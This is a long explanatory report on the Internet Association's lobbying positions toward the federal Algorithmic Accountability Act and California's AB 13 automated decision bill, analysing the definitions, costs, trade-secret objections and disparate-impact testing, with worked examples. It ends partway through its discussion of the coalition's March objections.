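# The Internet Association's lobbying on algorithmic accountability and automated decision bills

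## What was the Internet Association, and what did the Algorithmic Accountability Act propose?

The Internet Association was a Washington trade group that lobbied for large internet companies from 2012 until the end of 2021. Its founders included Google, Amazon, eBay and Facebook, and its members at various times included Microsoft, Netflix, Airbnb, Uber and PayPal. During the association's last three years, lawmakers in Congress and the states were writing bills on what they called algorithmic accountability, which would require companies to examine the software they use to make decisions about people. The best-known federal proposal was the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019. It never became law, but its main requirement, that companies assess their own systems in writing, reappears in later bills, including the California bill that the association fought in 2021.

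Michael Beckerman founded the association and ran it for most of its existence. K. Dane Snowden, who came from a cable lobbying group, was its last president. The association had its headquarters in Washington and other offices in Sacramento, Albany, Chicago, Seattle and London, so it could work on state bills as well as federal ones.

The association's broad membership became a problem. It still listed 42 members in November 2021, according to Williams (2021), in *CEO DATELINE Report*. They ranged from Amazon and Google down to the home-cleaning service Handy and the genealogy site Ancestry.com, and Bloomberg Law's *Tech Loses Once-Powerful Lobbying Group Amid Industry Divisions* (2021) reports that the group struggled to balance their competing interests. Axios' *Scoop* (2021), which broke the news that Microsoft and Uber were leaving, attributes the group's fading influence partly to its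 doing no work on competition and antitrust, then the industry's most pressing issues. A month later, on 15 December 2021, the board announced that the association would close by the end of the year. An unnamed source in Axios' *Internet Association, once a top tech lobby, to fold* (2021) said Microsoft's exit had put the group in a financial crisis, and that paralysis on big policy issues had already hampered it.

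Given this history, the association's silence on a bill is poor evidence of support or opposition. A group that needs agreement among dozens of companies may stay quiet because its members disagree, because the bill is unlikely to pass, or because each company prefers to lobby for itself.

### What a lobbying document proves

Trade groups leave several kinds of documents, some more useful as evidence than others. A letter to a committee on the group's own letterhead is about the best evidence available, because it names a bill, usually a particular version, and commits the group to a position and to reasons. Testimony at a hearing carries similar authority, at least in the written statement, which the group prepares in advance. But hearings are often about a subject rather than a particular bill, so a witness's praise for fairness doesn't show that the group supports any specific legislation.

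In comments to a government agency, a group answers questions the agency has chosen. The comments can show in detail how the group thinks about a topic such as testing for bias, but they don't reliably show its position on a bill before Congress.

Coalition letters are harder to interpret because one organisation writes them and others sign. A signature shows that the association was willing to support the letter's position publicly, but not who came up with the arguments or which ones the association cared about.

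Federal law also requires lobbyists to file quarterly reports on the issues and bills they worked on and the money involved. Lobbyists do not have to report which side they took, so an entry for a bill shows that the association lobbied on it, but not whether it wanted to defeat, amend or pass the bill.

The association made no known public statement on the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019. Its views on biased algorithms and on assessments appear in documents about other proposals.

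### Bias, disparate impact, audits and assessments

Algorithmic bias occurs when software produces systematically worse results for some group of people, often because of patterns it learned from historical data. Suppose a company buys software to sort job applications, and the software's makers trained it on records of the people the company hired over the past ten years, most of whom were men. The software learns which features of a CV went with being hired, and some of those features (a sport, a college, an unbroken run of employment) are more common among men. It then passes men more often than equally able women, even though nobody programmed it to prefer men and its data may not include applicants' sex.

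The older concept of disparate impact, from US discrimination law, fits this case. A rule or system has a disparate impact when it disproportionately harms a legally protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. MacCarthy (2019), in *An Examination of the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019*, a working paper for a transatlantic group on content moderation and free expression, sets out the analysis in three steps. The first is to establish whether there is a disproportionate effect. If there is, the second is to assess whether the policy that causes it serves a valid purpose, and how well. The third is to determine whether there is another way to achieve that purpose with less harm to the group.

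For the first step, employers often use the 80% rule, a rule of thumb that one group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of another's. If the screen passes 100 of 1,000 men and 60 of 1,000 women, the rates are 10% and 6%. The women's rate is only 60% of the men's, so the screen fails. It may still be lawful, depending on the other two steps.

Something similar happened at Amazon. According to MacCarthy, the company trained a system on historical data to identify promising software engineers, ran disparate impact analyses and found that the system disproportionately rejected women. Amazon fixed the factors responsible, then found others it could not fix and abandoned the project.

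Amazon audited its system, meaning that it tested how the system behaved. Outsiders can run audits too, for instance by feeding a hiring screen pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name. An impact assessment is a written study of a system's purpose, data, accuracy, bias and privacy risks by the company or agency responsible for it. It may report the results of an audit, but it need not include one. The difference matters for legislation because a company can describe a system sincerely and at length without measuring whom it turns away.

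### The 2019 Act

Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, all Democrats, introduced identical bills in the Senate and House on 10 April 2019. The bills outlined requirements for companies and directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to write the detailed regulations within two years.

The bill defined an automated decision system very broadly, as any computational process, from machine learning to ordinary statistics, that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making, that impacts consumers". Software that only ranked candidates for a recruiter would count, so a company could not avoid the definition by having a person make the final decision. MacCarthy reads the definition as broad enough to cover ad targeting, search engines, facial recognition and fraud detection, which made up much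 of what the association's larger members sold.

The bill's duties applied to companies under the FTC's jurisdiction that had more than $50 million in annual gross receipts or data on more than a million consumers or devices. They also applied to data brokers of any size, which trade in information about people who are not their customers.

These companies would have had to assess only their high-risk systems. A system was high-risk if it met any one of these conditions:

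- It posed a significant risk to the privacy or security of personal information, or a significant risk of inaccurate, unfair, biased or discriminatory decisions.
- It altered people's legal rights or otherwise affected them significantly, on the strength of attempts to analyse or predict sensitive matters such as their work performance, health, finances, behaviour or location.
- It involved information about a significant number of people's race, religion, political opinions, health, sexuality, criminal convictions or similar traits.
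- It systematically monitored a large, publicly accessible place.
- It met some further criterion that the FTC chose to add.

The hiring screen clearly meets the second condition because it predicts work performance. MacCarthy reads the condition as also covering the systems platforms use to detect hate speech and disinformation, since these might label someone a member of a hate group based on their interests and behaviour. The first condition is partly circular, because a company may not know whether its system carries a significant risk of bias until it has done the study that the condition is meant to trigger.

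An assessment had to describe the system in detail, weigh its costs and benefits, identify its risks, and explain what the company had done to reduce them. The risks included biased and discriminatory decisions and threats to privacy and security. The assessment also had to cover the training data. Companies had to assess new systems before using them, and existing ones as often as the FTC thought necessary. They were to consult independent auditors and technology experts "if reasonably possible". High-risk databases of personal information needed a separate assessment, limited to privacy and security. MacCarthy traces the basic design to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which already required companies to study the risks of their data processing.

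The bill was less clear than its sponsors suggested about what a company had to do after finding a problem. When Wyden (2019) introduced it in the Senate, he said it "requires companies to correct any issues they discover". The text required them only to "reasonably address in a timely manner the results of the impact assessments". This is a looser duty, and the FTC's interpretation of "reasonably" would have mattered a lot to companies that depend on targeted advertising. MacCarthy gives the example of an advertisement for well-paid jobs that a targeting system shows mostly to men. The FTC could have decided that the only reasonable response was to give women about the same chance of seeing it. He thought this would be a substantial intrusion into the advertising market, but clearly within the power the bill conferred.

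Companies would have decided at their "sole discretion" whether to publish the results, and they would not have had to disclose source code or explain individual decisions. The FTC would have enforced the regulations as it enforces its rules against unfair or deceptive practices.

The sponsors' press release, the Office of Sen. Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Booker, Clarke Introduce Bill Requiring Companies To Target Bias* (2019), quotes Clarke as saying that algorithms "shouldn't have an exemption from our anti-discrimination laws". MacCarthy replies that they had none. The release's example, a federal housing discrimination charge against Facebook over its advertising tools, rested on the Fair Housing Act of 1968. He argues that the bill would mainly have added to existing law where it was unclear, such as when a facial recognition program is less accurate for Black people, or a bank website shows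 its best credit card offers only to some visitors. That seems right about substantive discrimination law, but it understates the procedural change. The Act would have made companies look for discrimination themselves, whereas existing law mostly punished it after someone had detected it.

### What became of it

Clarke's House bill had 32 sponsors, all Democrats. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced and to a subcommittee the next day. The bill tracker LegiScan's page, *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019), records no later action. LegiScan lists the Senate bill, sponsored only by Wyden and Booker, as dead after its referral to the Commerce Committee. MacCarthy predicted in October 2019 that the proposal would not pass alone but might be included in a national privacy law, which Congress also did not pass.

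The sponsors reintroduced the bill in February 2022, weeks after the association had closed, so the association never had to take a position on the later versions. According to *Clarke, Wyden and Booker Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022), from the Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke, the sponsors had consulted dozens of experts and advocacy groups and clarified which algorithms and companies the bill covered. They also added provisions for a public repository of automated decision systems at the FTC and 75 new staff to enforce the law.

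The next Senate text, the U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), replaces the high-risk conditions with a list of "critical decisions". These are decisions with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a person's access to, or the cost or terms of, education, employment, essential utilities, family planning, financial services, healthcare, housing or legal services. The FTC could add comparable categories. The list plainly covers hiring screens but not content moderation, and a search engine or ad system would be covered only where it helped to make a critical decision. The 2023 text therefore looks much less threatening to a social network's core business than the 2019 text did.

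In another respect, the 2023 text was broader, because it added suppliers of automated systems used in critical decisions. For companies that use these systems, it kept the $50 million and one-million-consumer thresholds, with an alternative test of $250 million in equity value. For suppliers, the threshold was $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity value. If a large retailer bought its hiring screen from a software firm with $8 million a year in receipts, both would have to assess it. Under the 2019 Act, the software firm probably would not have been covered unless it held data on more than a million people.

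The 2023 text also made explicit that companies would have to test whether a system performed differently by race, sex, age, disability and several other traits, alone or in combination. They would have to document how they identified those traits, including through stand-ins such as ZIP codes. The testing duty would cover only traits on which the company had information, and all the requirements would apply only "to the extent possible". A company that could not meet one, perhaps because demographic data was too sensitive to collect, would have to record why. The duty to act on the findings became a duty to "attempt to eliminate or mitigate" likely material harm and to record the reasons for any harm left in place.

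The sponsors compromised on disclosure. Companies would keep the full assessment but send the FTC a summary, including the evaluation of differences between groups, before deploying a new system and every year afterwards. The FTC would publish a limited subset of this information in a public repository: the company's name, the decision at issue, where possible the sources of data and the kinds of performance measure, and a link for anyone who wants to contest a decision. It would not have to publish the results of the bias tests. The FTC would have two years to write the regulations, which would take effect two years after that.

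Wyden introduced the current version in the Senate in June 2025, and Clarke followed in the House that September. State attorneys general could sue under it, and state and local laws would remain in force (BillTrack50, 2025). The bill has eight sponsors in the Senate (LegiScan, *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, 2025) and 31 in the House (LegiScan), again all Democrats. In late summer 2026, both bills were still in their original committees. They lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

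The next Congress will be friendlier to the proposal, since Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that they intend to introduce many AI bills in January, but it is uncertain whether this proposal will be one of them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the form of the effort as still unclear, and McQue (2026) expects stiff opposition from the Trump administration in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*. Clarke also has a second bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which combines impact assessments with a section on discrimination.

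## What did the association tell Congress about biased algorithms and mandatory assessments?

The Internet Association (2019) gave Congress its fullest known account of biased algorithms in a letter dated 5 March, five weeks before the Algorithmic Accountability Act was introduced. Sean Perryman, the association's director of diversity and inclusion policy, wrote to the House Subcommittee on Consumer Protection and Commerce shortly before its hearing on the lack of diversity among technology workers. He accepted that algorithms can reproduce discrimination and recommended that companies test for it, but he did not say whether the law should require them to.

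The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's official record, *Inclusion in Tech* (2020), shows that the subcommittee's chair, Jan Schakowsky, opened the hearing with examples of biased technology. These included algorithms that led to harsher sentences for minorities and soap dispensers that failed to recognise the hands of Black and Latino users. Yvette Clarke, who would soon sponsor the House version of the Act, attended. Schakowsky submitted the association's letter for the record, but nobody could question the association about it because it had no witness there. LegiScan shows that Clarke's bill later went to the same subcommittee.

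### The six voluntary practices

The letter opens with workforce diversity and then turns to bias in products, which Perryman traced largely to "biases in datasets that reflect societal biases". He warned that such data could perpetuate past discrimination, a substantial concession from a group that represented Google, Facebook and Amazon. His explanation fits the example of a hiring screen that learns a company's old preference for men, but it leaves out choices that companies make themselves. A company decides whether the screen should predict who would have got the job in the past or who would do it well, and what score an applicant needs. Either choice can put women at a disadvantage even if the data are accurate.

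Perryman wrote that "many" members used "some or all" of six practices:

- having people review and work with AI, and employing ethicists to watch for bias;
- recruiting and keeping diverse staff, and placing AI research centres in underrepresented parts of the world;
- putting diverse staff in charge of AI projects, to catch bias at the planning stage;
- training algorithms on data from varied sources, and teaching employees to remove bias from data;
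- auditing what algorithms produce, and making it explainable;
- developing good practice through industry working groups such as the Partnership on AI.

These are sensible measures, but "some or all" commits the members to very little. A company that recruited widely and did nothing else would qualify. Only an audit of the output would show directly that a hiring screen passed fewer women than men. A human reviewer could easily miss the gap, because a recruiter who sees only the applicants who passed the screen cannot notice who is missing.

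Perryman did not say how many members audited their products, how they measured bias or what result would make them withdraw a product. He was more specific about workforces, saying that many companies tracked their diversity, published annual reports and set goals. He proposed nothing similar for products, such as publishing error rates for different groups, nor any outside check or legal duty. He did not mention Amazon's decision to abandon its recruiting system, which would have been good evidence that a company's own audits can have consequences.

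He did want government to make its data open. He praised the OPEN Government Data Act, which gives access to government data in machine-readable form, and argued that such laws help companies train better systems and reduce bias. He also supported public-private groups to study the technology. He ended by calling on policymakers and companies to ensure unbiased products "without stifling innovation", though he did not say what would stifle it.

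Much of what Perryman recommended, particularly testing data and auditing results, would have fit in an assessment under the Act. The association praised voluntary audits, but its letter is consistent with either opposing any mandate or accepting one that follows what its members already do.

### Data, privacy and explanations

Perryman also claimed that access to larger datasets helps combat bias. The association had made this argument at more length in 2018, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, asked for comments on consumer privacy. The agency had proposed that companies keep the data they collect to a reasonable minimum. The Internet Association replied that collecting too little could itself cause discrimination, because AI trained on small or irrelevant datasets may learn discriminatory correlations. Its example was Street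 Bump, an app that used smartphone sensors to detect potholes in Boston. The app directed repairs towards wealthier neighbourhoods, where more people carried phones.

The example supports a narrower point than the association wanted to make. Street Bump's data was unrepresentative, but limits on data collection didn't cause the problem. Collecting more information from the same phones would only have improved the city's picture of the same streets. More data also doesn't correct for historical discrimination. If a company mostly hired men, hiring software trained on another ten years of its records would learn the same preference more reliably. A better argument for collecting more data is that a company needs to know or estimate applicants' sex and race before it can compare how its software treats different groups.

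On accountability more generally, the association said in its 2018 comments that it wanted a national privacy law enforced by regulators, but also room for outside certification, self-regulation and safe harbours, which shield companies from some liability if they follow approved practices. It cited the online advertising industry's privacy principles, which are monitored by an independent programme run by the Council of Better Business Bureaus. So the association was willing to endorse an outside check on privacy practices, whereas Perryman suggested none for bias.

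The association said it was "premature" to conclude that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) needed powers to write rules and impose civil penalties under a privacy law that nobody had yet drafted. The comment is relevant because the Act would have relied on FTC regulations for nearly all its detail, but it was about a possible privacy law and was not a position on the Act itself.

In *Written Testimony* to the Senate Commerce Committee on 27 February, the association's president discussed privacy but did not address algorithmic bias (Beckerman, 2019), although the principles he attached list anti-discrimination laws among the strong protections already in force. He said that platforms which infer people's interests, for recommendations or advertising, may show users those inferences and let them remove any they dislike. That gives people some control over what they see, but a woman wouldn't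 learn from it that a platform had shown a well-paid job mostly to men.

This testimony could be read as showing that the association supported the Act or that it opposed it. Beckerman said privacy law should favour structures for "assessing and mitigating risk", which sounds much like an impact assessment. But he also warned against laws that are "overly prescriptive" about processes, and a company might describe a duty to write impact assessments that way. He wanted the law to concentrate on "tangible harm", but did not discuss whether that includes missing a job advertisement, which is debatable.

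The association later joined two other trade groups in comments on AI and intellectual property for the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. In *Comments of Internet Association, High Tech Inventors Alliance, TechNet*, the three groups acknowledged that machine learning produces models that "may not be comprehensible to human experts". This doesn't contradict Perryman outright, since engineers can often partly explain a result from a model they don't fully understand, but it does make his promise of explainable output harder to keep than his one-line mention suggests.

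The groups argued that inventors who cannot say exactly how a neural network reaches its results can still meet the disclosure requirements for patents by describing its structure, the functions of its parts and the type of data needed to build it. A company could presumably give the same description in an impact assessment, though the groups did not make that connection or discuss audits for bias. They opposed any early change to global intellectual property rules and any requirement that companies license the material their algorithms learn from. In its privacy comments and in Perryman's letter, the association had defended access to data as a way to reduce bias. Here the groups argued that algorithms need large amounts of material to work at all.

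### The 2019 Act and the lobbying disclosures

The association made no known public statement for or against the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019. About a month after that Act was introduced, the association published its *Statement On The Reintroduction Of The AI In Government Act*, in which Perryman thanked Senators Gardner and Schatz for a bill to promote the use of AI in federal agencies and welcomed collaboration between government and business. Nextgov's *Lawmakers Reintroduce Bill to Prioritize AI Adoption in Government* (2019) listed the association among the bill's supporters on 9 May, alongside Microsoft and Facebook. The bill was easy for the association to support because it dealt with the government's own use of AI, and several of the association's members sold technology to the government.

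ProPublica's *Lobbying by The Internet Association* lists the bills that the association cited in its lobbying disclosures. The list includes the 2018 version of the AI in Government Act and several privacy bills, but not S. 1108 or H.R. 2231, the Senate and House versions of the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019. A second ProPublica page with the same title, which covers outside lobbyists such as Steven Elmendorf, doesn't list either version.

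ProPublica's lists contain mistakes. They seem to match bill numbers automatically, and Congress reuses the numbers every two years, so S. 866 appears both as a patent bill and as a bill for the families of slain police officers. But this sort of error would add a wrong bill rather than remove the right one, and neither list has an S. 1108 or an H.R. 2231 from any Congress. The database can pick up the Act, since both numbers appear in ProPublica's *Lobbying by American Civil Liberties Union*. The more serious limitation is that a filing may describe an issue in general words without citing a bill, so the association's lobbyists could have discussed the Act with congressional staff without it appearing on these lists.

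Even an entry for the Act would not show whether the association supported or opposed it, just as the American Civil Liberties Union's entry does not show that group's position.

The association had a practical reason to follow the bill. Its main federal goal in 2019 was a national privacy law, which Beckerman wanted the president to sign that year. MacCarthy thought that members of the Congressional Black Caucus had enough influence in the House to block any privacy law that ignored algorithmic bias. Negotiations never reached the point where the association might have had to decide how much mandatory assessment to accept in exchange for a single national standard, and no known document records what it would have said.

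### What other organisations argued

There was little public reaction to the Act. In October 2019 MacCarthy cited only one response to its introduction, an article by two law scholars, though a few organisations had also commented or soon would. Their arguments show what was in dispute but are not evidence of the association's views.

The most detailed criticism came from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. Joshua New's main objection, in *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act*, was that the bill held algorithms to a different standard from people. He argued that decisions with a high risk of harm should meet the same standard whether a person or a program makes them, and that singling out software would discourage companies from using AI. He is right that the standard of fairness should be the same, but his argument is less persuasive against a special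 duty to investigate software. One program can repeat the same mistake on every applicant to hundreds of employers, and its makers can rerun it on test cases, which nobody can do with a recruiter's judgement on a given day.

His complaint that the Act exempted most companies with less than $50 million in receipts is harder to answer, because a small lender can treat an applicant as unfairly as a large one. People usually defend such thresholds by citing the cost of compliance, which doesn't address the harm. He also pointed out that developers update software constantly, and that the bill gave them no guidance on fitting assessments into this process. He thought its definition of high risk would catch harmless uses of data, such as a clothing shop's analysis of how many of its customers are women.

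New proposed rewarding companies for voluntary assessments instead of making assessments mandatory. If the FTC found that an algorithm had harmed consumers, a company that had assessed it properly would be presumed to have had no ill intent, and would get perhaps 30 or 60 days to fix the problem. He wanted companies to publish their assessments with trade secrets removed, which is more than the bill required. But protection from liability is valuable only to a company that faces liability, so companies would have the least reason to volunteer where existing discrimination law is unclear, as MacCarthy thought it was for several uses of algorithms.

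The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that supported regulation, responded on the day the sponsors introduced the bill. In *Lawmakers Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2019), EPIC argued that transparency about algorithms can reduce bias, and said it had already urged Congress to require "Algorithmic Fairness Assessments" before anyone adopts an automated decision tool. The notice is only a paragraph long and doesn't discuss cost or scope.

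MacCarthy made a fuller argument, although his paper analyzes the bill rather than campaigning for it. Companies already ran disparate impact analyses to reduce their legal risk in areas such as employment, so the Act would have extended a familiar exercise to new uses, which weakens the claim that the duty was unworkable. He also recommended that platforms assess the software they use to find hate speech and terrorist material, whether or not Congress acted. An error by this software can get a person barred from a platform, entered in a shared database or reported to the police, and the harm is worse if such errors affect one group more often.

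According to MacCarthy, the law scholars Margot Kaminski and Andrew Selbst praised the Act but wanted more enforcement, more public input and a clearer statement that algorithmic bias is illegal. They suggested an FTC report to inform the public without exposing trade secrets. The technology industry was not united against mandatory assessments either. MacCarthy notes that the chipmaker Intel had drafted its own privacy bill, which would have required companies to study whether their automated decisions were "reasonably free of bias and error".

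When the sponsors reintroduced the bill in February 2022, BSA, a trade group for makers of business software, agreed that the law should require every organisation that develops or uses high-risk AI to carry out impact assessments (BSA, 2022). It asked for changes to how the requirement would work, including a clearer focus on high-risk systems and a sensible division of responsibility between developers and the organisations that use their products. BSA had already published its own method for assessments, so a mandate may have looked less daunting to its members than it would have in 2019. Its members also sold mainly to other businesses, while the Internet Association represented social networks and online marketplaces as well.

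## Why did the association oppose California's automated decision bill, and did its objections hold up?

The Internet Association opposed California's AB 13 in 2021 by signing three letters that the California Chamber of Commerce wrote for a coalition of business groups. The coalition argued mainly that the bill defined an automated decision system too broadly, would cost too much and would expose trade secrets. The coalition was largely right about the definition, but its other objections were weaker, and some no longer applied to the bill by the time the coalition raised them.

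Groups representing insurers, banks and carmakers signed the same letters, so they are only a rough guide to the association's own priorities.

### Three versions, three letters

Ed Chau, the Democrat who chaired the State Assembly's privacy committee, introduced AB 13 in December 2020. Its sponsor, which in California means the outside group promoting a bill, was the Greenlining Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the racial wealth gap. Chau's similar bill, AB 2269, had died in the privacy committee earlier that year. The two bills defined an automated decision system identically, in language taken almost word for word from the federal Algorithmic Accountability Act, with "persons" in place of "consumers". They differed elsewhere, although CDIA (2021), a trade group for companies that handle consumer data, calls them identical. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2269*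 (2020) defined an impact assessment much as the federal Act did, while AB 13 instead listed the contents of a yearly report.

The federal Act limited its broad definition by exempting most smaller companies and requiring assessments only of high-risk systems. AB 13 had neither limit at first. Its original wording, preserved as struck-out text in the California Legislature's *2021 Bill Text CA A.B. 13* (2021), would have required any "digital or software company" that created or distributed a system to test it continually for bias. The company would also have had to determine whether the system disproportionately harmed a protected group, whether it served a legitimate interest, and whether alternatives would do less harm, and to report to a state department every year. A company that failed to report would have had 60 days after a warning to comply before facing a civil penalty. The law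 firm O'Melveny's *Algorithmic Bias?* (2020) noted that the bill gave individuals no right to sue.

In its first letter, on 8 March, the California Chamber of Commerce (2021) said the bill would burden "any business using any computational process". Chau (2021) had described the bill almost as broadly in *Assembly Bill (AB) 13*, but the text covered companies that made or distributed systems. A shop that used a spreadsheet had no duties, although the spreadsheet's maker might. This would not have reassured the association, since many of its members made software.

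On 25 March Chau narrowed the bill to cover only systems that state agencies bought for high-risk uses. The Washington State Legislature (2021) had received a bill on government procurement of automated decision systems that January. Under the amended AB 13, an agency could not consider a bid for a high-risk system unless it included an impact assessment. After awarding the contract, the agency would write its own report, with a plan to reduce any disparate impacts, and the state's Department of Technology would publish both documents. Cities and counties could choose to require assessments. In its second letter, on 2 April, the California Chamber of Commerce (2021) welcomed the narrower scope but still opposed the bill.

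The Assembly passed AB 13 on 1 June by 52 votes to 16. Under the 24 June version, agencies only had to "encourage" bidders to submit an assessment, and the Department of Technology had to inventory the high-risk systems that state agencies already used. The California Chamber of Commerce (2021) sent its third letter to the full Senate on 15 July.

| Objection | 8 March | 2 April | 15 July |
|---|---|---|---|
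| The definition is too broad or unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compliance costs too much | Yes | Yes, for state contracts | Only as a deterrent to bidding |
| Companies will have to reveal confidential information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Discrimination law already covers the problem | Yes | No | No |
| Companies will have to collect data on protected groups | Yes | No | No |
| The bill deters tools that reduce human bias | Yes | No | No |
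| The new privacy agency should act first | Yes | No | Yes |
| A voluntary assessment will become compulsory in practice | No | No | Yes |
| An assessment may amount to admitting discrimination | No | No | Yes |

### Is a calculator an automated decision system?

The coalition's complaint that the bill was too broad was strongest against the first version. The coalition's examples included a program that works out someone's tax bracket and a search bar on a shop's website. Both could plausibly "facilitate" a human decision, and the bill had no high-risk test to exclude them.

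The March rewrite replaced the federal definition with one covering a process that issues "a score, classification, recommendation, or other simplified output" that supports or replaces human decisions and materially affects people. It defined a simplified output as one "composed of fewer dimensions than the respective inputs used to generate it". The coalition objected that this described a pocket calculator, because adding 1 and 2 to get 3 reduces two dimensions to one.

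Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2021), which Chau chaired, replied that the coalition had misunderstood the word "dimension". If a one-inch string is joined to a two-inch string, the inputs and the three-inch output are all lengths, so on the staff's account the number of dimensions has not fallen.

This reply doesn't settle the matter, because staff treated a dimension as a kind of quantity, such as length. In statistics and machine learning, a dimension usually means a variable, so a calculator that takes the pair (*x*, *y*) and returns *x* + *y* turns two dimensions into one, as the coalition said. The staff's reading would also have excluded some scores that the bill was meant to cover and names in its definition. If an agency ranks job applicants by adding up their marks on three tests, the inputs and the total are all marks, so by the string argument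 the total is not a simplified output.

The bill's other conditions exclude most uses of a calculator, since adding 1 and 2 supports no decision and affects nobody. But if a caseworker adds a family's two monthly wages, $1,000 and $2,000, and refuses benefits because the limit is $2,800, the sum supports a decision that materially affects the family. The decision also affects their economic interests, which was enough to make the use high-risk. Read literally, the bill would have required an impact assessment from anyone bidding to supply the calculator. The coalition had found a real fault in the drafting, although no sensible official would have wanted such an assessment.

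The June version of the bill tried to exclude ordinary tools by exempting any tool "that does not automate, support, or replace human decisionmaking processes", and gave calculators, spreadsheets and junk email filters as examples. The coalition complained that this merely restated the definition with the word "not" inserted. That was a fair criticism, because a caseworker's calculator does support a decision, so it is unclear whether the exemption covers it. A blanket exemption for the listed tools would have been clearer, but exempting all spreadsheets would have been risky because an agency could build a scoring system in one.

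Chau then agreed to cover only systems that "substantially assist or replace human discretionary decisionmaking", according to a staff analysis for a hearing on 13 July (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2021). That wording probably excludes the calculator, because the caseworker has no discretion over a fixed income limit. It might also exclude complex software that applies fixed rules for benefits, which can do a lot of damage if someone codes the rules wrongly.

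The coalition also won changes to the definition of a high-risk application. The April version included any use with "the potential to result in" inaccurate or biased decisions, and the coalition pointed out that every computer system has the potential to be inaccurate. Assembly staff replied that the definition took a system's purpose and context into account, so harmless errors would not count. Even so, the June version required that such decisions be "likely", and the July amendments replaced this condition with a requirement of a likely "high impact" on someone's legal rights, health or economic interests.

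### Cost and the voluntary assessment

In March the coalition said compliance costs could "cripple" many companies, but gave no estimate. In April it argued that assessments would slow procurement, raise the price of contracts and shut out small businesses. Assembly staff accepted that purchases might take longer and cost more. They considered this reasonable for systems that could seriously harm people, and thought the state might save money by avoiding lawsuits.

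Their main example was a Michigan system that wrongly accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. Fewer than 8% of the accusations survived appeal. Senate staff added that the system had cost the state $47 million, with millions more in lawsuits. The example shows how expensive a bad purchase can be, but not how often an impact assessment would have prevented one. Assembly staff listed the bill's fiscal effect as unknown and did not answer the point about small businesses, which AB 13, unlike the federal Act, never exempted.

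By July the assessments were voluntary, but the coalition argued that they would become a "de facto requirement" because agencies would favour bidders who supplied them. Senate staff noted that making the assessments mandatory would also solve this problem. The coalition's prediction was probably correct, since an agency choosing between two similar products has good reason to prefer the one whose maker has explained how it tested for bias. But the association had told Congress in March 2019 that auditing algorithms' outputs was good practice, so any member that followed its advice would already have had much of the material needed for an assessment.

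Consumer Reports thought the mandatory version of the bill was too weak. It wanted the bill to cover systems that agencies built themselves and to make vendors report significant changes to their software after the sale.

### Trade secrets and public disclosure

The coalition's first complaint was fair, because the original bill required companies to send details of their systems to a state department and had no confidentiality clause. However, the bill did not require the department to publish the reports. The 25 March version did, but it exempted trade secrets. The coalition still told the committee that AB 13 lacked protections for trade secrets, although its argument was only that a city or county that chose to demand assessments might ask for too much. Staff replied that the bill did not require local agencies to demand anything. That is true, but it would not help a company bidding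 for a contract with an agency that chose to.

Staff had a better argument on the principle. They wrote that the government should not use a system for consequential decisions if the company cannot explain it well enough to complete the assessment without revealing its secrets.

The June version went further. It let the Department of Technology publish an assessment but required it to keep "strictly confidential" any proprietary information or intellectual property that a company disclosed. The coalition nevertheless told senators on 15 July, wrongly, that there was "nothing in the bill" to protect the assessment or preclude its public disclosure. Senate staff had described the clause in their analysis for the hearing two days earlier, which also quotes the coalition making the same claim. The coalition could accurately have said that the department could still publish the rest of an assessment,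 including a company's account of the groups its system might disadvantage.

The coalition's other new objection was that, by requiring that account, the assessment would make a company "essentially admit to potential violations" of the Unruh Civil Rights Act, California's law on equal treatment by businesses. A system with a disparate impact may still be lawful, so describing the impact doesn't amount to admitting a violation. But a plaintiff's lawyer could use a published assessment, and the bill offered no protection to companies that reported problems honestly. Senate staff replied that the coalition seemed to prefer leaving such harms unexamined, and that companies could correct their systems before bidding. This gives the state a reason to want the information but doesn't remove the legal risk to companies.

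### The objections that staff never answered

Three of the March objections disappeared before the first committee hearing, so the legislature's staff never replied to them.

One of the association's objections was that Californians could already bring disparate impact claims, whether or not a company had used an algorithm. But such claims depend on someone discovering the harm and being able to prove it. When Arkansas introduced an algorithm to allocate Medicaid services in 2016, an estimated 19% of beneficiaries wrongly lost some of their benefits. Courts found that beneficiaries could not effectively challenge the system because they had no way of knowing what went into its decisions.

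The coalition also argued that companies would have to collect data on race, sex and other protected traits, which many of them deliberately avoided doing. It was right that a test for disparate impact needs this information. Suppose a hiring screen passes 150 of 600 applicants. Without group labels, the company knows only that the overall pass rate is 25%. If 400 applicants belong to group A and 200 to group B, that figure is consistent with very different results:

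| | Group A passes | Group B passes | B's rate as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 100 of 400 (25%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 100% |
| Large disparity | 130 of 400 (32.5%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 31% |

The second screen fails the 80% rule badly, but both screens produce the same total, so the unlabelled data can't be used to tell them apart.

Instead of asking every applicant for their race and storing the answer, the company could ask a sample of volunteers or estimate group membership from other information. Suppose it guesses correctly for 90% of each group, and its mistakes are unrelated to who passes. In the second case, it would calculate pass rates of about 31% and 14%. These rates understate the gap, but the screen still clearly fails. The original bill did not prescribe any of these methods.

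The coalition said that collecting such data violated "basic principles of data minimization". This argument is in tension with the association's own 2018 comments to the Commerce Department, in which it warned that collecting too little data could cause discrimination.

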